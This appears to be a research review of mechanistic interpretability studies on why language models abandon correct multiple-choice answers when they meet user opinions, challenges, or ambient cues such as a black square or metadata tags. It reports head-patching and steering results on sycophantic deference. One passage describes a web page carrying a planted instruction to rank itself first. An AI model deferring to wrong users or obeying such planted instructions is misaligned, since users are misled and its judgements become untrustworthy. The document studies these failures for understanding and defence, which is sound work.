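If each cue had its own heads, these figures would be close to the 1% to 6% found for random heads. The two highest-ranked heads in Llama and the three highest-ranked in Gemma stayed the same whichever cue type was left out. Each figure is based on only 32 to 40 flips, so the differences between cue types may be noise.

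The distractor fact is the most useful of the four cues for distinguishing deference from priming, because it doesn't express anyone's belief about the answer. Heads chosen without any distractor facts still reversed most of the flips those facts caused. This is the strongest evidence so far that a user's opinion and a cue with no social content act through the same heads.

Low confidence is unlikely to be the shared cause behind the overlap. Confidence on the plain question did predict flips to some extent, but when the researchers steered models towards higher confidence, flips became rarer in 7 of 13 settings and more common in the other 6.

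The result is weaker in a larger model. In Qwen-2.5-14B, patching the top eight heads reversed 44% of the flips, and patching 16 heads reversed 58%. The cues may still share a mechanism in this model that is spread over many heads, but these figures don't establish that, and the researchers ran the leave-one-out test only in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

The link from readers to writers is also less certain than their names suggest. Gupta and colleagues tested it only in Gemma-2-2b, on 76 flips caused by suggested answers. Patching three readers reversed 17 of the flips, but only 1 when the writers' outputs were held fixed, so the readers do seem to act through the writers. However, patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips, and 3 with the writers' outputs held fixed, so the writers evidently pass on information from many heads.

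In Llama-3.1-8B, the three writers are in layers 15 and 17, and two of the three named readers are in layers 18 and 20. Information at the answer position moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so those two readers cannot send information to the writers. The patching results support a shared group of heads, mainly the writers, much better than they support a two-step circuit.

### How a head picks an option

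Sun and colleagues found some of the same heads using a different method. In each of their four models, they patched every head on questions where a user's argument had changed the answer. One or two heads stood out, and they call these *decision heads*. In Llama-3-8B, patching head 24 of layer 17 raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the next best head.

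The head with the same number is the main writer in Llama-3.1-8B, the successor of that model. Both teams also studied the same checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B and again singled out the same head. This agreement is impressive because one study used long arguments as cues and the other used mostly short hints.

The persuasion study also explains what such a head does. Suppose a user argues at length that air is mostly oxygen and then lists the four options.

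1. While the model processes the options, heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the argument and alter the vectors at the option tokens.
2. This changes a *routing score* for each option, s = u · r, where r is the residual stream vector at the end of the option and u is a fixed direction. The score for oxygen rises relative to the score for nitrogen.
3. At the answer position, the decision head attends to the options roughly in proportion to exp(ks), where k is a positive number, so most of its attention now goes to oxygen.
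4. The head copies the identity of that option into the residual stream, and the model answers B.

The researchers checked these steps by intervening on them. When they artificially raised an option's score, the models chose it more often, while changes in random directions had almost no effect. In Llama-3-8B, they also restored only the decision head's attention pattern, leaving the information at each position as it was in the persuasive prompt. This raised the probability of the right answer by 42 points, almost as much as restoring the head's whole output.

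The head's output mostly encodes a choice of option. Its outputs form four clusters, one for each letter, and a successful argument moves the output from the right answer's cluster to the cluster for the user's answer. There is little sign of a gradual loss of confidence in between.

The first two steps work only if the argument comes before the options, as it does in these prompts, because in this kind of model a token's vector can't depend on later text. If "I think the answer is B" comes after the list, it can't change the vectors at the options. It would have to affect the decision head at the answer position, by changing which features the head attends to. A highlight inside the list could change the vector at the highlighted option directly. All three cues could therefore affect the same decision head by different routes.

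The same heads also respond to text that no user endorses. In a second task, the models had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained a planted instruction to rank it first. Patching the decision heads in Llama and OLMo again had the largest effect. The instruction comes from the material under evaluation instead of the person asking, but it isn't an ambient cue, because it asserts something.

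### Valid evidence uses the same heads

Sun and colleagues also tested the decision heads on questions where changing the answer was right, to see whether the heads respond only to misleading text. Each question was unanswerable at first, and one of the options was that it could not be answered. A longer version of the text supplied the missing information. They took one head's output from the run with the longer text and inserted it into the run with the shorter one.

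The decision heads in Llama and Gemma had the largest effect of any head in their models. The one in OLMo ranked second, and the two in Qwen ranked first and third. Transferring a single head's output was enough to produce the newly supported answer on 40% to 47% of the questions in Llama, Gemma and OLMo, but on at most 6% in Qwen, because that model's preference for the "unknown" option was too strong. The heads evidently help models choose an option based on the text, whether it contains a misleading argument or real information.

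In OLMo-2-7B, the decision head is also the head whose ablation lowered accuracy on questions without cues, so it seems to be part of how the model normally answers multiple-choice questions.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar overlap between misleading and helpful cues when they scaled a model's attention to a cue. They added ln λ to the attention scores for the cue's tokens in every layer, which multiplies the attention weights by λ before the model rescales them to sum to one. At λ = 1 nothing changes, and at λ = 0 later tokens cannot attend to the cue.

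Gemma-2-2b received the cue "I think the answer is X" with a wrong option on one set of questions and the right option on another. With the wrong option, the model chose that option 84% of the time, compared with 14% without the cue. Setting the scaling factor λ to 0.1 lowered this to 31%, removing 75% of the cue's effect. With the right option, the same setting lowered accuracy from 98% to 67%. Accuracy was 57% when the cue was invisible, so the scaling also removed 76% of the benefit. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, the scaling removed 85% of the harm and 60% of the benefit.

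This result shows that reducing attention to a cue is a poor defence, because the model doesn't process wrong suggestions separately from correct ones. It doesn't show that opinions and ambient cues share a mechanism, because the test used only opinions, the scaling affected every layer, and any cue will matter less if the model attends to it less.

### Challenges that name no option

When a user challenges a correct answer without proposing another, the model has no answer letter to copy, so if the same heads are involved, they must do more than respond to repetition. Gupta and colleagues tested such challenges in conversations where the model answered correctly, the user challenged the answer, and the assistant gave a scripted reply before the final request. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2b abandoned the correct answer in more than a third of cases.

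Patching heads that the researchers had chosen in advance reversed 75% of these retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%. The Llama result fell short of the 50% criterion they had set, and only the writer heads contributed to it.

The researchers also blocked attention to both the challenge and the scripted reply in six middle layers. Retractions fell from 37% to 0% in Llama and from 36% to 1% in Gemma, while blocking attention in six random layers left the rate at 36%. However, this is only partly a test of social pressure, because the scripted reply named another option in about 40% of the conversations, and blocking attention to the challenge alone still left retraction rates of 30% and 27%, even when the block covered every layer.

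These results suggest that the shared heads help to carry a purely social cue, at least in Gemma. They are evidence against the idea that the heads only copy letters, but they don't show how the model recognises a challenge. Other heads could do that and pass the result to the writers.

### Agreement and the detection of errors

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports a further link between social and non-social processing. The paper compares two tasks in twelve models. In one, a user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, with no user's belief involved. For each task, the paper ranks the attention heads by how much their average output differs between right and wrong answers.

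In Gemma-2-2B, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%. Pandey also traced the connections between heads in two models and found that almost exactly the same connections mattered for both tasks.

But these heads function differently from the writers. Patching the writers makes Gemma-2-2b follow the user less. When Pandey silenced his 13 shared heads in the same model, its agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false statements hardly changed (69% before and 70% after). He concludes that the heads carry a signal that the statement is wrong, which normally helps the model resist agreeing. In Qwen3-8B, however, silencing the shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points.

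The study also shows that two tasks can use the same heads without sharing a signal. Pandey added a third task, in which the model agrees or disagrees with matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, the most important heads for this task again overlapped with those for the other two far more than expected by chance. But the direction in activation space for these opinions was nearly unrelated to the direction for factual errors. The cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) had an absolute value below 0.14, compared with 0.43 to 0.81 for the two factual tasks.

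Shared heads alone don't establish a shared mechanism. Patching replaces a head's entire output, so the four cues that Gupta and colleagues studied could in principle pass through the same heads as different signals. This seems unlikely for the decision heads, because their output is mostly the identity of an option. The overlap is harder to interpret for heads in earlier layers.

### Answers without option letters

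The shared heads matter much less when a question has no lettered options, as in most conversations. Gupta and colleagues asked open trivia questions in which the user stated a wrong belief. The stated belief flipped 154 answers in Gemma-2-2b, and patching the circuit reversed 16% of them, compared with 1% to 7% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the circuit reversed 4 of 56 flips, one more than the best random set, while patching only the writers reversed 10 of the 56.

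A milder change had a similar effect. The researchers kept the options but had the user state the content of the wrong one, and asked the model to answer in words. Patching the heads then reversed 20% of the flips in Gemma and 15% in Llama, while patching random heads reversed 4% or less. The heads still contribute, but their large effect in the standard tests seems to depend on the model having to choose a letter. The persuasion study doesn't test this, because it used only multiple-choice questions. A model that defers to its user in ordinary conversation may do so largely through other components.

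### The untested black square

None of the four cues in the main patching experiment is a visual mark. Even the distractor fact is a sentence that mentions the option, so it could work partly by repetition. The black square would be a better test. Gupta and colleagues included it among the cues they held out to test whether their findings generalised, but they report no head patching for it, only two less direct results.

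In Gemma-2-2b, how strongly the readers attended to the cued letter separated flips from resisted cues almost perfectly for the black square. A randomly chosen flip scored higher than a randomly chosen resisted cue at least 98% of the time. But readers also attend to a letter when the model is about to choose it for other reasons. In two other models, with no cue in the prompt, the readers attended most to a given wrong letter in 22% to 47% of the cases where the model chose that letter, and in only 4% of those where it answered correctly. The attention could therefore be a result of the flip instead of its cause.

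The other result comes from two successive training stages of Tulu-3-8B, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B. The later stage was more susceptible to the black square. Exchanging the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two versions moved each about half to three-quarters of the way towards the other's susceptibility. In a test on the held-back cues, exchanging one random set of layers had an effect close to the lower end of that range. Attention in the middle layers thus seems to affect how strongly the model follows the square. But the exchange involved every head in those layers, so it doesn't show whether the eight heads that reverse opinion flips would also reverse flips caused by a mark.

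## The case for separate mechanisms

An earlier study led by the same researcher did include the black square, and its results point towards separate mechanisms. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations* (July 2026), Gupta and colleagues looked for the direction in activation space that separates flips from resisted cues, for seven cue types in five model families. Different cues often had different directions, and in Llama the direction for the black square was almost unrelated to the one for a user's opinion. However, subtracting one cue's direction also undid many of the flips that other cues caused, which would be hard to explain if the mechanisms were entirely separate.

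### A direction for each cue

The researchers used the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B because most of the base models rarely flipped in this setup. They computed a separate probe direction d for each cue by subtracting the average activations on resisted prompts from the average on flipped prompts.

Suppose that an activation vector had only two numbers. For prompts with a user's opinion, the activations average (5, 3) when the model changes its answer and (2, −1) when it keeps it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the opinion direction, (0.6, 0.8). For the black square, the averages are (6, 0) and (2, 3), so the difference is (4, −3) and the direction is (0.8, −0.6).

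The cosine between two directions of length one is their dot product, here 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0, so they are unrelated. If the difference for the square had been (4, 3), the cosine would have been 0.96, and the two cues would have nearly the same direction.

Subtracting 5 times the opinion direction from (5, 3) gives (2, −1), the average for resisted opinions. Subtracting 5 times the square's direction instead gives (1, 6), which scores 5.4 on the opinion direction, the same as (5, 3). If opinion flips depended only on that score, subtracting the square's direction could not undo them.

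The real vectors are much longer, because the researchers joined the activations of all layers end to end. In Llama this gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.

For each direction, both averages come from prompts with the same cue, so their shared wording cancels out in the subtraction. A difference between the opinion direction and the square's direction is therefore not just caused by the words "I think" or the ■ symbol. It could still reflect the layout of the prompt, if the model represents an upcoming answer change differently after a series of worked examples than after a single question.

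### How well the directions hold up

Each cue type except the betting task used questions from four datasets. To check that a direction wasn't specific to one dataset, the researchers computed it from three and used it to score prompts from the fourth. The table shows the average *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted prompt (0.5 is chance).

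| Cue type | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Planted earlier answer | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.71 | – |
| Distractor fact | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Distractor argument | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Wrong few-shot example | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Black square | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

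OLMo followed the planted answer about 99% of the time, so there were too few resisted prompts for this test. In all 116 remaining combinations of model, cue and dataset, the cue's direction beat random directions. But the black square's direction is one of the weaker ones, and in Llama it predicts flips in a new dataset only a little better than chance.

A direction could also score well by encoding a particular answer letter, if the cues pointed to some letters more often than others. Balancing the letters changed the average AUROC by no more than about 0.04 in any model, so this is not the main explanation for the scores.

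Steering showed that the directions affect the answer. The researchers chose a steering strength for each model that preserved at least 90% of the answers the cue had not changed. At that strength, subtracting a cue's own direction restored the right answer on 7% to 20% of flips, compared with under 5% for a random direction. Most flips remained, so the directions capture only part of what makes a model follow a cue.

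### Opinions and black squares

The black square is the nearest stand-in for a checkmark, and the suggested answer is the nearest stand-in for an opinion. The directions for these two cues are similar in Qwen and unrelated in Llama. The table shows the cosine between the suggested-answer direction and the directions for four other cues.

| Cue type | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor fact | 0.85 | 0.56 |
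| Wrong few-shot example | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Black square | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Planted earlier answer | 0.34 | −0.25 |

In Qwen, the suggested answer, distractor fact, wrong few-shot example and black square cluster tightly, with pairwise cosines between 0.72 and 0.85. A probe built from one of these cues also predicts flips caused by the others, with an average AUROC of 0.79. In Llama the average is 0.55, close to chance.

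Llama therefore fits the suggestion by Chua and colleagues that false patterns and stated answers work differently, and Qwen doesn't.

Noise isn't enough to explain the cosine of 0.04 between Llama's averaged directions for the black square and the suggested answer. The black square's direction is noisier, with versions computed from different datasets having an average cosine of 0.22 with each other, compared with 0.62 for the suggested answer. But if the two cues had the same underlying direction and the datasets differed only by random noise, the cosine between the averaged directions should still be about 0.68.

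The other three models fall between Qwen and Llama. Gupta and colleagues compared directions from single datasets to test whether the four cues in Qwen's cluster were more similar to each other than other pairs of cues were. The average cosine was 0.63 within the cluster and 0.17 outside it in Qwen, 0.32 and 0.24 in Gemma, and 0.20 and 0.13 in Mistral. It was 0.07 for both in Llama, and 0.25 and 0.29 in OLMo.

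The difference is statistically significant in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, although the test in Qwen is circular because the researchers picked the cluster by looking at Qwen's cosines. Llama and OLMo lack the cluster for different reasons. OLMo's four directions overlap about as much as Gemma's, but no more than OLMo's other directions do, while Llama's four directions mostly overlap very little.

These differences do not match the division between social and non-social cues. In both Qwen and Llama, the cue in the table closest to the user's opinion is the distractor fact, which does not express anyone's belief about the answer. The planted earlier answer is furthest from the opinion, although, like the opinion, it states an answer outright. If the directions reflected deference and priming, we would expect the planted answer to be closer to the opinion than the distractor fact is.

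The most consistent result across models is the low cosine similarity between a planted answer and a user's suggestion: −0.25 in Llama, 0.12 in Mistral, 0.33 in OLMo, 0.34 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. In four of the five models, the similarity is no higher than the average for all pairs of cues. The OLMo figure is unreliable because the model did not adopt the planted answer on only 28 prompts, 26 of them from one dataset. In the other models, the two cues seem to have at least partly different effects, possibly because the planted answer appears as the model's own reply and the suggestion comes from the user.

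### Using one cue's direction on another

In Llama and Qwen, the researchers tested whether different directions have different effects by subtracting each cue's direction on flips that other cues had caused. The table shows the share of flips that returned to the right answer, averaged over cues.

| Direction subtracted | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's own | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Another cue's | 21.9% | 13.3% |
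| Random | 0.8% | 4.4% |

Measured from the random baseline, another cue's direction is about 74% as effective as the cue's own in Llama and 63% in Qwen. If the mechanisms were completely separate, it would be no better than a random direction, and if there were a single shared mechanism, it would be as good as the cue's own. The results therefore support partial overlap much better than full separation.

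The amount of transfer in Llama is surprising because its single-dataset directions for different cues have an average cosine of only 0.07. If only the component along a cue's own direction mattered, as in the two-number example, another cue's direction should have had roughly 7% of the effect. Transfer was weaker in Qwen even though its directions are more alike, so cosines seem to be a poor guide to whether two directions have the same effect.

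*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on five other traits in two models. Steering vectors that point in clearly different directions can change behaviour in the same way, so a vector's effect does not show that it represents a particular concept. A cosine near zero between the vectors for opinions and black squares therefore does not prove that the mechanisms are separate.

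The transfer results have limits too. The researchers steered Llama five times as strongly here as in the earlier test, and at that strength it kept fewer than 90% of its correct answers. Some of the recovery could come from a broad disturbance that these directions cause and random ones don't. The paper also averages over all pairs of cues and gives no separate figure for using the opinion direction on flips caused by the black square.

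### A professor's opinion and a metadata tag

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested an opinion and an ambient cue in the same models. In some prompts a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer, and in others a block of XML metadata pointed to one. On general-knowledge questions, the professor's opinion lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 69% to 52%, and the metadata lowered it to 61%. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, the opinion lowered accuracy from 81% to 65%, and the metadata lowered it to 41%.

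The larger model was much more sensitive to the metadata than the smaller one, but the two were about equally sensitive to the opinion. This suggests that the two effects can vary separately, but it is only a single dissociation, and the models differ in many ways besides their response to cues. For example, the larger one may be better at interpreting XML.

The steering experiments in the same study concern whether a model's written reasoning mentions the cue. In Gemma-3-12B, vectors built from one cue worked about as well on other cues as those cues' own vectors did. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with how well the target cue's own vector worked (0.87), but had almost no correlation with how well the transferred vector worked on its original cue (0.11).

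A model may have a common mechanism for mentioning opinions and metadata in its reasoning, but the steering effects were small. In Gemma-3-12B, steering with each cue's own vector increased mentions of the professor by 6 percentage points and mentions of the metadata by 4. Steering barely changed the share of cued answers, from 71% to 70%, so these vectors don't explain why the model follows either cue.

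### Agreement and praise

Two other studies argue that sycophancy itself consists of several mechanisms. If so, deference would not be a single cause that we could compare with priming. Neither study includes an ambient cue.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's wrong claim, agreeing with a correct claim, and praising the user. They used arithmetic and simple facts that the model reliably got right when nobody stated an opinion. In one example, a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model replies "I think 18 − 12 = 5", sometimes after a compliment.

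The researchers wrote these replies themselves and computed a direction for each behaviour from the activations at the end of the reply. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with wrong and correct claims were almost identical in the early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly unrelated by layer 25 (about 0.07). The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Wording could explain much of the separation between praise and agreement, because the praise examples contain compliments and the others don't. The researchers varied the compliments and added neutral or negated remarks such as "You are not exceptional", so the direction doesn't depend on a single word. It could still represent flattering language in general, which we would expect to differ from agreement.

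The replies differ only in the answer they give, so wording is a less likely explanation for the split between the two kinds of agreement. But one reply is false and the other is true, so the direction for agreeing with wrong claims may partly represent false statements.

Steering seemed to confirm that the behaviours were independent. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for wrong agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. Adding the direction for praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the most affected other behaviour by 0.4. The researchers measured praise on separate prompts, in which the model completed the words "you are".

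However, a single mechanism for both kinds of agreement could produce the same results. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly all the correct claims and almost none of the wrong ones. A direction that made it agree with everything would therefore have increased agreement with wrong claims and left agreement with correct claims almost unchanged. To test the direction for correct agreement, the researchers made the model agree less. This could reduce agreement with correct claims, but agreement with wrong claims was already close to zero and could barely fall further.

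Harder questions about common misconceptions avoid this problem. The model agreed with misinformation from the user in 49.8% of its answers to these questions and with true claims in 6.2%. Adding the direction for wrong agreement increased wrong agreement to 52.7% and barely changed correct agreement. Adding the direction for correct agreement increased correct agreement to 9.1% and wrong agreement by 0.9 points. The two directions seem to have different effects, but the effects are much smaller than in the arithmetic test.

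### Three styles of giving in

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tried to distinguish between reasons for agreeing with someone. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a friend seeking support for a bad plan. For each situation, they used the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) to have the model play one of several characters. One character agreed out of warmth, another to win approval, and a third to avoid conflict. A fourth was honest and balanced.

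The replies were hard to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini identified the right character out of five for 57.8% of replies, compared with 20% for guessing. But a probe on the model's activations perfectly distinguished four of the characters, the three agreeable ones and the balanced one, from layer 14 onwards. The fifth character, which only GPT-4o-mini had to consider, was explicitly anti-sycophantic.

The contrast is less striking than it looks because the judge saw only the reply, while the probe read activations that the model had computed from the character description. Each character had one fixed description, so the probe could have achieved its perfect score just by detecting traces of that description's wording.

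Jain and colleagues addressed this with 80 new scenarios that described no character. A new probe separated the three kinds of agreement with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the scenarios still differed systematically in content. Those meant to produce warm agreement involved vulnerable people seeking reassurance, those for approval-seeking offered rewards, and those for conflict avoidance contained threats. A classifier given only the scenario text might have separated them just as well. They acknowledge that patterns in the text could explain the separation.

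A better test is to apply the probe trained on the character prompts to the new scenarios. Without any adjustment, it was right 35% of the time at layer 18, about the same as guessing among three options. Standardising the two sets of activations separately raised accuracy to 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. The two sets therefore share some information about the kind of agreement, but much less than the perfect scores suggest.

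The attention heads were also less distinct than the activations. The researchers tested 96 heads, and removing any one of 26 of them affected the warm character noticeably more than the other two. No head mattered specifically for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance.

### Different directions can feed the same heads

The most important objection to the case for separate mechanisms is that the same attention head can respond to several directions. In the two-number example, suppose a later head responds to 7x + y, where x and y are the two activations. An opinion that flips the answer changes the activations by (3, 4), and a black square that flips it changes them by (4, −3). Both changes raise the head's response by 25, although their directions are unrelated. Patching that head could therefore reverse both kinds of flip.

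This would reconcile the separate directions with the shared heads in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. In Llama, the directions for a planted answer and a user's suggestion point slightly away from each other. Yet heads that the researchers selected without using planted answers reversed almost all the flips that planted answers caused.

The method for computing directions may also miss what the heads have in common. The decision heads that Sun and colleagues found mostly encode an option's identity. Because the cued letter varies between prompts, the averages over flips and over resisted prompts both mix all the letters, and much of the letter information should cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. The remaining direction could differ between cues even if the same heads selected the answer every time.

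Against this objection, each cue's own direction restored more answers on average than other cues' directions did, in both Llama and Qwen. Gupta and colleagues also computed a pooled direction from all the cues except one and used it to predict flips caused by the omitted cue. The omitted cue's own direction predicted those flips better in every case they tested. If the activations at the answer position differed between flips and resisted prompts in the same way for every cue, the pooled direction should have done about as well.

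Some of this advantage may come from the format of the prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between steering vectors computed from the same datasets with different prompt formats. Even among the prompts that already contained an answer, the cosines ranged from 0.25 to 0.86. The black square comes with several worked examples and the suggested answer doesn't, so format could account for part of the difference between their directions. Comparing directions for the same opinion with and without worked examples would show how large that part is.

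## The case for separate inputs and a shared answer stage

Cues with different directions could still flip answers through the same heads if each cue entered the model by its own route and the routes met where the model picks an option. Patching a cued prompt can't show this by itself, because it finds both the heads that bring in the cue and the heads that help produce the new answer, without distinguishing them. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) separated these two groups for stated opinions in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* by adding a prompt in which the answer changes without any cue.

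### Three versions of each question

The study covers the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. For the atmosphere question, the three prompts would be:

- Plain: the question and its four options. The model answers C, nitrogen.
- Deceptive: the same text with the user's opinion, "I believe the answer is (B)". The model answers B, oxygen.
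- Label-swapped: no opinion, but the letters of nitrogen and oxygen change places while the words stay where they were, as in "(A) argon (C) oxygen (B) nitrogen (D) carbon dioxide". The model answers B, which is now right.

Each prompt ends with the first words of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token is the answer letter.

The researchers kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, still did so after they swapped the letters or the texts of the right option and each wrong one, and changed its answer to match at least one wrong opinion. In Llama, 32.8% of the questions that met the first two conditions also met the third. If several wrong opinions changed the answer, the researchers used the most effective one. Their results therefore describe flips on questions that the model otherwise answers correctly and reliably, and the selection makes the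 flip rate 100% before any intervention.

### The opinion arrives before the answer

To find out when the opinion takes effect, Chen and colleagues patched the whole residual stream at the answer position, one layer at a time, with its value from the plain prompt. They measured the result by the *normalised logit difference*. If Δ is the logit of the original letter minus the logit of the new one, this is

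(Δ after patching − Δ before patching) / (Δ on the plain prompt − Δ before patching).

Suppose C leads B by 4 logits on the plain prompt and trails it by 2 when the prompt includes the user's opinion. If patching layer 14 puts C ahead by 1, the normalised difference is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5, so the patch undid half of the opinion's effect. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

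Patching a very early layer does nothing, because attention heads in later layers can still attend to the opinion in the prompt. Patching starts to work only once some of the opinion's effect has reached the answer position, around layer 12 in Llama, which has 32 layers numbered from 0. In the label-swapped prompt, patching has almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large one from layer 17.

A second method, the *logit lens*, gives the same boundary. It applies the model's final output step to the residual stream of an earlier layer, to see which answer the model would favour if processing stopped there. On the plain prompt, the right letter's probability is 0.23 at layer 16, close to the 0.25 expected by chance among four letters, and first exceeds 0.4 at layer 17. The opinion therefore affects processing several layers before any letter is readable. The order is the same in Mistral and Gemma,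 where the answer becomes readable at layers 18 and 28 respectively.

### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

The deceptive prompt and the label-swapped prompt both change the answer from C to B, so a head that only helps produce the letter should matter in both. A head that carries the opinion should matter only in the deceptive prompt, because the label-swapped prompt contains no opinion. Chen and colleagues patched every head at the answer position in both prompts and compared the effects.

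From layer 17 onwards, the same heads mattered in both cases, and their effects in the two cases had a correlation of 0.85. Chen's team calls the strongest of these heads *answer retrieval heads*. Before layer 17, the correlation was only 0.26, and the heads with large effects, the *opinion heads*, had them only in the deceptive prompt.

The low correlation adds little to the layer-by-layer result. Almost nothing before layer 17 affects the label-swapped answer, so the early heads' effects on it are all close to zero and could hardly correlate strongly with anything. The high correlation is more informative because it shows that the late heads don't respond specifically to opinions, or even to cues.

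Probes on the heads' outputs support this division. The opinion heads' outputs strongly encode the letter the user named, but not the right letter in either prompt. The retrieval heads' outputs encode whichever letter the model is about to give, which is the right letter on the plain prompt and the user's letter when the prompt includes the opinion.

### Removing the opinion heads' signal

Patching four opinion heads in Llama with their outputs from the plain prompt lowered the flip rate from 100% to 13.5%. The other two models needed more heads. The table also shows the effects of ablating opinion heads one at a time (setting a head's output to zero). Each gain or loss is the largest for any one head, in percentage points.

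| Model | Flip rate after patching | Gain in accuracy with the opinion | Loss of accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads) | 17.8 | 5.3 |

The small losses in the last column suggest that the opinion heads are not needed for answering in general, unlike the OLMo head whose ablation lowered accuracy by 17 points. But the study doesn't report the effect of ablating randomly chosen heads.

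The large effect of ablating one head in Llama also contrasts with Gupta and colleagues' result in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. In four of their five models, ablating the best of the 40 to 50 heads they searched lowered the flip rate by at most one percentage point more than ablating a random head. They replaced each head's output with its average instead of zero, which is usually a milder change, and they measured the effect on all the questions the model knew instead of only those that had flipped. The two teams may also have ablated different heads.

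The user's opinion was wrong in all of these tests. The opinion heads encode the letter that the user named, so they probably carry correct opinions too, and removing the heads would then also remove the benefit of good advice. The tests don't show why the model gives the opinion weight. The same heads could carry the opinion whether the model treats it as evidence or has learned to agree for other reasons.

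Silencing the heads that Pandey found made Gemma-2-2B agree with wrong users more often. Chen and colleagues think these heads probably respond to whether a statement is true, because Pandey compared prompts containing correct and incorrect opinions, rather than prompts with and without an opinion.

### More than a repeated letter

An induction head would work well on the standard prompt. The user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", the model's reply begins with the same words, and copying what followed them the first time gives B. The opinion heads might therefore have been repeating text without representing anything about an opinion.

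To check this, the researchers changed the format and patched the early heads again. For Llama, the first three rows of the table compare each head's effect in the new and original formats. The last row compares "Are you sure?" with the second-turn opinion, both of which follow a correct answer.

| New format | Correlation between the heads' effects | Top ten heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia question with a free-form answer | 0.85 | 8 |
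| Opinion given in a second turn, after a correct answer | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion that describes the answer | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?" with no answer proposed (compared with the second-turn opinion) | 0.27 | 4 |

The trivia questions have no option letters, so the heads can't only be tracking letters. For each question, the user's wrong answer was the model's next-best guess, and the researchers compared the logits of the first tokens of the two answers. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak effect of the reader-writer circuit on free-form answers in the same model. A high correlation only shows that the same heads matter most, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many free-form answers their patches restored. The circuit may also be missing some of the opinion heads that matter for such answers.

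The best evidence against repetition is that the same opinion heads also carried opinions that describe an answer without naming it. For the atmosphere question, the user might say "I believe the answer is the gas that fires need to burn" instead of naming B or oxygen. A language model wrote 7,428 such descriptions for the benchmark, with a median length of ten words, and an automatic check rejected any that contained the option's letter or a content word from the option.

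In all three models, the descriptions also flipped a larger share of questions than the letters did. If flips came mainly from repeating the letter, the descriptions should have caused fewer. Sun and colleagues found that describing an answer reduced flips, but they compared descriptions with arguments that gave the answer's full name rather than just its letter. A bare letter may be a weaker cue than either a name or a description.

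Chen and colleagues also tested the opinion heads for the two properties of an induction head. They gave the model 50 random tokens followed by the same sequence again. During the repeat, an induction head should attend to the token that came next the first time and raise that token's logit. Seven of Llama's 1,024 heads were in the top 5% on both measures, and none of the ten opinion heads was among them.

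This test is weaker than the one with descriptions because it counts only what a head adds directly to a token's logit. An early head could read the letter B and pass it to later heads, and still score close to zero for copying. Five of the 20 strongest opinion heads in Mistral, and three of 20 in Gemma, attended to the text as induction heads do, although none of them copied it directly.

Neither test rules out looser priming, in which a description makes the answer it describes more likely. A useful control would be the sentence "One of these is the gas that fires need to burn", which describes the option without endorsing it. If the opinion heads responded just as strongly to that sentence, they would be carrying the mention of an option rather than the user's belief.

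### A reference to an option

An opinion head might carry the answer itself, or only a reference that later heads use to look it up, just as "the second one" identifies an item only if you have the right list. To find out which, Chen and colleagues paired unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and moved a head's output from one question to the other.

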